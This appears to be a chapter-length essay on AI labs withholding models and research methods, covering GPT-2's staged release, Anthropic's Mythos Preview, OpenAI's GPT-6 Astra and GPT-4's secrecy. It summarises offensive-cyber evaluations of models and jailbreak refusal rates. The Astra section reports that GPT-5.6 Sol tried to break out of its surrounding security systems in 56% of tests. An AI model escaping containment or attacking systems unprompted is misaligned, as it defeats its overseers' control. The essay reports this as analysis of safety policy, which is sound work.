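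The partners' results were less comforting. The Middlebury team retrained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. In the Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. In its release post, OpenAI cited the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model.

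This reasoning about marginal risk is sound but incomplete. The full model added little to what people could already download, but they could download the 774-million-parameter version only because OpenAI had published it three months earlier. A developer that compares each version only with its own previous release could publish a very dangerous model through a series of small steps, none of which looked risky.

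The evidence was also only loosely connected to the decisions. In August, OpenAI released a larger model and wrote in the same post that research on how convincing people found synthetic text made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. It didn't say which findings would be bad enough, and the Middlebury results evidently didn't change the plan.

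### How hard GPT-2 was to copy

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replication came from two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training their version at about $50,000 in rented computing. They published the model, arguing that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that defenders needed large language models to detect machine-written text.

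Copying GPT-2 was easy by the standards of AI research, but the students had help. They adapted code that another laboratory had written for Grover, a similar model, and Google provided the computing power. A spammer with $50,000 would have had to find the skills and hardware elsewhere, and might well have decided it was cheaper to pay people to write spam.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also rebuilt the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In *Addendum*, a later post about the quality of his version, he explained that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed for a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

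Writing for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues concluded from the replications that "security through obscurity", or relying on others not knowing how something works, wasn't a valid strategy for GPT-2 once the company had described the model and released a small version. Still, as late as August no one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, although some private groups had one. OpenAI's decision had kept such a model off the open internet for about six months.

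### The objections and OpenAI's replies

The Verge collected the main objections at the time. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said that withholding the model "put academics at a big disadvantage". Most of them couldn't afford to rebuild it to check OpenAI's results, though a government planning a propaganda campaign easily could. If she was right, the restriction mainly hindered people who posed no threat. She also said, according to VentureBeat, that students and academics with the fewest resources would suffer most.

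Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the company was "acutely aware" of this trade-off and was considering ways to let more people test the model. OpenAI later signed up four institutions as research partners, after long negotiations over the legal terms. Anandkumar's objection still applied to almost everyone else.

Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. People who spread false stories usually copy and paste pieces of existing ones, he said, so writing quality rarely holds them back. Spam filters also look at signals such as the sender's IP address, which a fluent model doesn't disguise. He complained that OpenAI hadn't spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

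Brundage answered that OpenAI had consulted outside experts, and that its warning was about increasingly capable text generators in general as well as GPT-2. He conceded that the company should have distinguished between the two more clearly. Danger from future models is a reason to discuss publishing norms, but it doesn't justify withholding GPT-2. Brundage also argued that releasing the full model would be irreversible, which is true but doesn't answer Rao, who doubted that the release would do much harm.

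The remaining complaint was about publicity. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI that its makers had to lock up for the good of humanity. Rao blamed both the press and OpenAI, which had briefed reporters in advance under an embargo. The Next Web quoted a tweet in which Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. The digital rights group EFF thought the dangers deserved a debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at them without enough support. Brundage said the company had told journalists about the model's failures and hoped they would notice more for themselves. Some did, he said, though "perhaps not to the same extent we imagined".

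OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been easier, that people relied on social media more than ever, and that researchers had to consider misuse before releasing anything. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Brundage, told VentureBeat that they weren't confident the good uses would outweigh the bad.

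### Whether the lack of harm shows that the caution was wrong

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" when it released the full GPT-2 model, and people often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. But a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, so the outcome doesn't by itself show that the caution was unjustified.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early publication had a 10% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and that a delay would prevent a fifth of that harm but would itself do 5 units of harm. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 units, so waiting is right, even though nine times out of ten early publication would have caused no harm. An observer can infer little from one harmless outcome about whether the chance was 10% or 1%, and even less when the most capable wrongdoers are hard to observe, as they were here.

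The same reasoning doesn't excuse every warning. Harm is always possible, so a developer needs some reason, at the time, to think the danger is substantial. For GPT-2, OpenAI had samples of fluent text, a version it had retrained to write product reviews, and the general observation that people were already spreading disinformation. That was enough to justify studying the risk, but it was weak evidence for a public warning. Rao's doubts about whether better prose would help propagandists much were reasonable in February 2019, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

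The replications weaken OpenAI's case more than the lack of harm does. If a delay in the example would prevent only a hundredth of the harm, because so many others can build the model, the expected benefit falls to 1 unit, less than the loss from delaying. But the delay was short, OpenAI was open about its doubts, and its partners learned things about detection and persuasion that would have been harder to study in a hurry. A brief delay was defensible, but the benefit was probably small.

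Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, has since compared the episode to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when (cited in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, according to Willison, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, so withholding such a model could only have been a temporary measure.

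### Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, after a data leak, that Anthropic had a new, more powerful model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with a programme for using it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company didn't plan to make the model generally available.

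The misuse argument is unusually complete in this announcement. The danger was that attackers would use such a model to find flaws in banking systems, hospitals and power grids. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach the same level before long, so the delay had a rough time limit. The defenders' task was to find and repair the flaws first. The fourth step is therefore much more specific than it was in 2019, because software companies can fix bugs and send out updates, while there is no similar fix for people believing fake news.

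As evidence, Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. For the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

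Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of these flaws Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash of its description. A hash is a short string of characters that someone can compute from a document but can't practically turn back into it. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the original description, and anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the company had written that description by April. This method stops a company from inventing discoveries afterwards, and it lets a developer keep a secret while giving outsiders something to check later. Outsiders still can't use the hash to judge how serious a flaw is, so they have to wait for the description.

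*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published 244 pages on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, its first such document for a model it wasn't offering commercially. OpenAI published far less about GPT-2's dangers in February 2019, although a longer document doesn't by itself make a company's tests independent.

Anthropic went beyond its evidence when it wrote in the announcement that the new abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This policy may be sensible, and it would also benefit Anthropic as an American AI company, but the existence of bugs in FFmpeg doesn't show that it is needed.

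### Who got access, and how access widened

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

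These partners look after much of the world's software, so they were a sensible choice if the aim was to repair as much as possible quickly. They also gained an advantage over their competitors. A small security firm outside the programme had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use a better tool and advertise that they did.

Anthropic chose the participants itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, partly because outsiders who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. That worry applies to companies reporting on Mythos. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but it began the first stage without one.

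Access widened fairly quickly. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block help with hacking and some areas of biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Participants who already had Mythos Preview could use Claude Mythos 5, a new version with some of those safeguards lifted.

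In April, Anthropic had said that a wider release would require better safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try these on a less risky model. Fable 5 was the kind of product this condition described. But Anthropic never said how well the safeguards had to work, and it decided for itself that they worked well enough. Outsiders can't tell whether the company solved a hard problem in nine weeks or lowered its standard.

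### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos

The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems on its own tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the institute's results. One set of tasks was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025.

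The institute also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimated the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These tests had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ability is serious because many hospitals and schools run weakly defended networks, but it is more limited than what the most alarming reading of Anthropic's announcement would suggest.

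In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a broader review. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two abilities that people often confuse, finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the flaw to take control of a program. It combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

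Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received. Several tests had also become too easy to show a difference between the two models. Results can differ considerably between versions. The UK institute's first evaluation found that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but Epoch AI reports that the institute later saw the April version do so in 3 of 10 attempts.

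The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Glasswing's participants reported many more serious vulnerabilities after April, but they were also spending much more to find them, so earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding one in a large body of code, so this doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data between computers, provided a better test. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

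In April, Anthropic had stressed the model's ability both to find flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics fairly question the claim that it was a leap forward at finding flaws, but the case for the restriction depends more on exploits. In the post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named that ability as a primary reason for the careful rollout. They were most worried that the model could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and then join the parts together. The outside evidence is also strongest for this ability.

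### The charge that the warning was marketing

Security teams that hear a model is too good at hacking also learn that it would be good at their job. The warning can therefore attract customers, whereas warnings about danger usually put them off. Anthropic wrote that the abilities that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for fixing software. Its announcement was bound to work as advertising, whether or not anyone intended it to. This makes it hard to judge Anthropic's intentions from the announcement, so other evidence matters more.

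Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting the model, which counts against the charge. For nine weeks it withheld from most of its customers a finished model that, by its own account, had the highest scores yet on a range of coding tests. But this point is easy to overstate, because Anthropic could still sell its other models, it planned to charge Glasswing's participants after the credits ran out, and nine weeks of anticipation may have helped sales of Fable 5. Fortune noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has a motive to show growing sales, so the end of the restriction looks more commercially convenient than its beginning.

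The participation of Anthropic's rivals suggests that they found the model useful, but not necessarily that they believed it was too dangerous for everyone else. Defenders of the company can also point out that Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and would have little reason to lend their names to a competitor's publicity stunt. But participants received free credits and early warning of flaws in their own products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, including access to Mythos Preview for the participants.

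OpenAI's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, two days after Anthropic's announcement, that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small set of partners. OpenAI is unlikely to have developed the product in two days, so it had probably started before it saw how much attention Mythos would get. It may have seen the same danger or the same market, and quite possibly both.

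The UK institute's tests are the best evidence against the charge of exaggeration, because the institute used its own tasks and had no product to sell. The tests don't show what Anthropic's motives were.

A less flattering explanation for the limits is that Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity. A large model is expensive to run, and a company without enough chips might prefer to say that it was being careful. Anthropic did not cite a shortage in its announcement. A shortage would fit both the high price and the later drop. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the latest version, about two-thirds less. But prices also fall when a company learns to run its models more efficiently, and a company desperate for capacity would have been unwise to give away $100 million of usage.

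Later events make it less likely that capacity was the main explanation. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they should cost roughly the same to run. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why the public may use Fable while only vetted organisations may use Mythos. Capacity may still have affected the timing in April, when there was no Fable, but only Anthropic's internal records could settle that.

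### OpenAI's limits on Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra but reserve the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's safety policy defines that level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the definition. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. A written threshold is an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI had no stated standard for calling GPT-2 too risky.

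The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

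For ordinary users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added software to detect misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one such request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. This helps explain why OpenAI wanted to know who was using the version with fewer restrictions.

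OpenAI also warned that the model might attack systems without anyone asking it to. Vetting users does not prevent this, so the company said it was relying on training and monitoring instead. It reported that Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56% of the time.

The commercial interest was also more explicit than in the earlier cases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The customers for those services are the kind of organisation that gets access to the restricted abilities, so the restriction also creates a premium product. OpenAI said that access would expand from the testers to its defensive programme, Daybreak Blue, but it gave no date and did not specify a test result that would trigger the expansion.

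### How the three cases compare

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Attackers finding and exploiting flaws in essential software | Attacks by users, and unauthorised attacks by the model itself |
| Evidence open to outsiders | Samples, a paper and a small version; partners later studied the full model | Repaired flaws, hashes of others, a long report on the model, and tests by the UK institute | A written threshold and the company's own test results |
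| Who had access | Nobody outside at first except journalists, by one account; then four research partners | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Most users for ordinary work; a small group of testers for advanced cybersecurity |
| Commercial benefit | Publicity and recruitment; no product on sale | Publicity, paid use by participants, and demand for later models | A premium service in a market OpenAI wanted to enter |
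| Condition for ending the restriction | Further research, with no stated threshold | Better safeguards, with no stated threshold | Expansion to a defensive programme, with no date or threshold |

Between 2019 and 2026, the evidence of danger improved a great deal, and the restrictions became better suited to the danger. Fixing a flaw before attackers learn of it is a better use of a delay than waiting for the public to become more sceptical. But the conditions for ending the restrictions hardly improved. In each case the developer kept the power to decide when the wait had been long enough, and published nothing that would let anyone else work that out.

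The companies also gained more from restricting access in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the most obvious benefit it sought from the GPT-2 announcement was job applicants, whom it invited to apply in the last lines. The 2026 restrictions divided customers into groups and offered the most capable version to organisations with large security budgets. One can regard the Mythos warning as well founded even though it was profitable, and still think OpenAI exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 when it had little to gain.

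### From withholding models to vetting users

Anthropic has since made restricted access a permanent part of its business. On 6 October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks on hacking tasks. The programme has three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into one called Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted version, is available to vetted security teams and, through a similar scheme, to biologists. The number of organisations that may use such models has grown steadily, apart from an interruption in June, when the US government made Anthropic suspend access.

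Models on general sale have since caught up with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on it with safeguards switched off, though the version it sells to the public has them on. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview. The tasks may have changed between the two results, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is large.

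If the comparison is even roughly right, the public can now buy a model more capable of hacking than the one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April. Anthropic designs and runs both the filters and the vetting process meant to keep attackers from using those abilities. Its decision to sell the model is reasonable only if these safeguards work, so outsiders can't judge that decision without evidence about how often the filters fail and how the company checks the people it admits.

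## Withholding research methods for safety and for competition

A developer that sells access to a model can still publish how it built the model. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the mix of texts it learned from and the computing power used to train it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company left all of this out, citing both competition and safety. Other leading developers also now disclose less about their methods, though they don't all give the same reasons.

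### Two safety arguments for keeping methods secret

One argument for withholding methods is that others could follow them to build a dangerous system without the original developer's safeguards. Methods are less directly useful to a wrongdoer than weights, because someone who reads a paper still needs chips, data and skilled staff. The argument is therefore strongest for methods that make training much cheaper, because they increase the number of groups that could build the system. It is weak for methods that only a few very rich companies could afford to use, unless the concern is that one of those companies would build the dangerous system.

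The other argument is that if the leading developer publishes its methods, its rivals catch up, and it has less time for safety work before one of them overtakes it. This race argument doesn't assume that any developer is malicious, because even careful developers hurry when they fear that the others will.

When a developer says it kept a method secret to avoid helping competitors, it may believe that a race would be dangerous, or it may want to slow its rivals to make more money. Its motive is easier to judge from whether it spends the time it gains on testing and safeguards or just releases its next product sooner.

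### What OpenAI's founders planned

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, and openness was a large part of its appeal. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and to share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, its co-chair, presented wide access as a safety measure. He said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*).

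The founders had already discussed exceptions. Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman, the other co-chair, emailed Musk a plan that included a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to this one. The public announcement didn't mention this exception. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

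OpenAI also shaped the message to attract recruits. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote that it mainly had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the people OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk, commenting on a draft, wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI expected to pay less than its competitors but could offer freedom to publish instead.

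On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his colleagues an acquaintance's warning that open-source AI might increase the danger, with a link to a blog post. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post's argument. If an AI system can suddenly improve very fast, which he called a hard takeoff, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then OpenAI would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind if it published everything. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But for now, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

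OpenAI had no product to protect when Sutskever wrote his January 2016 email, so the email is good evidence that his safety concern was sincere. It is less useful for deciding when the company should stop sharing its research, because he didn't say how OpenAI would know it was close enough to building AI. His argument also depends on three assumptions he didn't defend: that AI would take off suddenly, that safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI, and that someone unscrupulous would have a great deal of hardware.

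OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit. A commentator in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from it that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That is too strong, because Sutskever gave recruitment as his reason for sharing at first but safety as a reason for stopping. Still, OpenAI (2024) invited suspicion by ending the quotation in the main text of its post just before the words about recruitment.

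### From private emails to the Charter

The public also learned that OpenAI might become less open. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired magazine. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". On an early version of its website, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI promised, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the same sentence, it said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This is the strictest of OpenAI's early statements because it allows secrecy for safety but not for profit.

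The promise is missing from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. There OpenAI still expected to publish less for safety's sake, and added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and said that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. OpenAI didn't connect the race to publishing in the Charter. Publishing less is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than helping a rival win, because it protects the developer's own lead.

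### What the Musk trial added

Musk's lawsuit, which a jury in Oakland heard in spring 2026, accused Altman and Brockman of turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that the two men had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritise safety, as OpenAI's founding charter required. The complaint about open source is hard to reconcile with Musk's "Yup".

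In their closing argument, OpenAI's lawyers said the company publicly removed the "open source" mission from its official papers in 2022 so that it would not accelerate competitors' progress, according to a paraphrase in KTVU's *Live updates*, a running account from the courtroom. A reporter's summary of a lawyer's speech is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The stated reason is also ambiguous, since a company could give it whether it was worried about a dangerous race or about its market share.

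Testimony from Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, shows that some staff feared a race. He recalled a February 2018 meeting, two months before the Charter, where Musk said he was leaving and would pursue artificial general intelligence elsewhere. Achiam objected that hurrying to build it was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam isn't a neutral witness, because he owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. KTVU's account of his testimony includes nothing about publication.

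The verdict settled none of this. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits because they found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Musk said he would appeal.

### The sentence in the GPT-4 report

By March 2023, OpenAI was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ran to about 100 pages, many of them about risks, but contained very little about how OpenAI had built the model. It disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data before adjusting it with human feedback. In a single sentence, OpenAI attributed the lack of further details to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its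 list of omitted details was open-ended, closing with "or similar".

The table sets out what each reason could contribute for each item on OpenAI's list.

| Omitted item | Possible safety reason | Possible competitive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, including model size | A well-funded group could copy the design, though the size alone would help it little | Rivals would avoid testing designs that fail |
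| Hardware | Hardly any, beyond showing what equipment is enough | It hints at costs and suppliers |
| Training compute | Others would learn how much they need | It reveals costs and efficiency |
| Dataset construction | Others could copy whatever produced dangerous abilities | Rivals could copy the selection and cleaning of data |
| Training method | A cheaper method could put a powerful model within reach of many more groups | Rivals would save years of experiments |

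Competition could justify withholding every item in the table. Safety is a fairly strong reason to withhold training methods but a weak one to withhold the type of hardware. Even for methods, the two reasons are hard to separate. Few organisations could have afforded to use GPT-4's training methods in 2023, and apart from governments most of them were OpenAI's commercial rivals. Keeping the methods from dangerous builders therefore meant keeping them from nearly the same organisations as keeping them from competitors.

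Because OpenAI cited safety and competition together, readers can't test either reason. OpenAI may have meant that each reason was enough alone, that only the two together were enough, or that competition explained some omissions and safety explained others. If a critic shows that knowing the model's size would help nobody do harm, OpenAI can agree and still withhold the number for competitive reasons. The company can also reply that it had a safety reason if another critic says it should not cite competition, given its promise about private benefit. A critic would have to defeat both reasons for the same item, without knowing which of them OpenAI had applied to it.

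OpenAI could have avoided this by stating, for example, that it withheld the training method for safety and the model's size for commercial reasons. That would have revealed neither the method nor the size. In its favour, the company admitted to a competitive motive, which it had not done in the Charter. It also planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

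The report also contains some evidence on the race argument. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent part of the seven months before the launch testing the model and improving its safeguards, so it used some of its lead for safety. It also consulted forecasters, who predicted that delaying the launch another six months or publicizing it more quietly would help keep it from accelerating the race. Either measure would have reduced OpenAI's sales or the attention it received, while leaving out the model's size reduced neither.

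### Sutskever ranks the reasons

The day after the launch, The Verge published an interview in which Sutskever, by then chief scientist, distinguished between competition and safety, which the report had cited together as reasons for withholding details. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more powerful and it became easier to do great harm with them.

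Sutskever, one of the people best placed to know, saw competition as the main reason for withholding GPT-4's methods. The safety reason was mostly about later models, as it had partly been with GPT-2 in 2019. A company may sensibly get into the habit of secrecy before it needs to, but its readers should be able to tell that it is doing so. Sutskever also told The Verge that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to share its research openly in the past. In 2016 he had called sharing everything the right strategy for the short term.

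The interviewer raised legal risk as a possible reason, one the report didn't mention. Developers train models on text from the internet, much of it under copyright, so a company that describes its data may invite lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld details of it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material.

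OpenAI has since said little about publishing as a principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not commit to publishing research. Openness had come to mean access to products, which is close to what Sutskever meant by the word in 2016. Wilfley and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao, who argues that unenforceable ethical statements make secrecy seem normal and hide departures from earlier commitments. The disappearance of the promise about private benefit fits her argument well, but the founders' emails fit it less well because they show that the founders expected from early on to publish less.

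### Publication policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives only a safety reason for withholding research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it publishes much of its safety research but generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. Outsiders can examine this policy more easily than OpenAI's statement because Anthropic named the kind of research it withholds and the harm it wants to avoid.

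Anthropic's argument for keeping some research private to avoid speeding up a race has weaknesses. The border between safety research and capability research is blurred. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Anthropic decides for itself which side of the border a paper falls on. It also releases powerful models, which shows rivals what is possible and encourages investors to fund them. Keeping its methods private is probably the smallest sacrifice a commercial company can make to avoid speeding up a race. Anthropic did once make a larger one. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

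The reported motives at Google DeepMind are mainly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The researchers said the laboratory had become increasingly reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. The company replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

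Google had learned that publishing research can help competitors. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If commercial interest is enough to make Google hold back papers, a similar restriction at OpenAI or Anthropic is hardly evidence that safety was the reason. The reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is more worrying than the embargo, because users may need to know about a model's weaknesses to avoid harm.

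### Reproducibility, outside scrutiny and Bostrom's reply

Researchers complained about the GPT-4 report as soon as it appeared. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that people couldn't make informed decisions about where the model would fail without knowing what had gone into it. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, discussed a case in which the missing information mattered. The engineer Horace He had given GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so the most likely explanation is that it had memorised the older solutions. But the test used only 20 problems, and the recent ones may have been harder. Anyone with access to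 the training data could have checked this explanation by searching the data for the old solutions. OpenAI ran its own checks for overlap between its tests and the training data, but nobody outside the company could repeat them.

These objections support different amounts of disclosure. Other researchers would need GPT-4's full methods to reproduce it, but a few trusted auditors with access to its training data could check whether it had memorised a test. A developer could give auditors that access without telling its rivals anything.

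The strongest reply to the demand for full publication predates GPT-4. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, accepted that more openness would probably benefit society in the short term. His concern was the later period when somebody is about to build very advanced AI. Publication reduces the leading developer's lead, and therefore how long it can delay for safety work and still finish first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 12 months ahead and a thorough safety programme would take 6 of them. It could run the programme and still finish first, but not if publishing its methods had cut its lead to 4 months.

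Bostrom's reply holds only if the leader is at least as careful as its pursuers and uses its lead to work on safety. If the leader hurries anyway, its secrecy benefits no one else. Bostrom worried mainly about openness with source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. His argument could justify withholding GPT-4's training method if OpenAI's lead mattered for safety in 2023, but it gives no reason to suppress a paper that shows a model to be unsafe.

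### OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress

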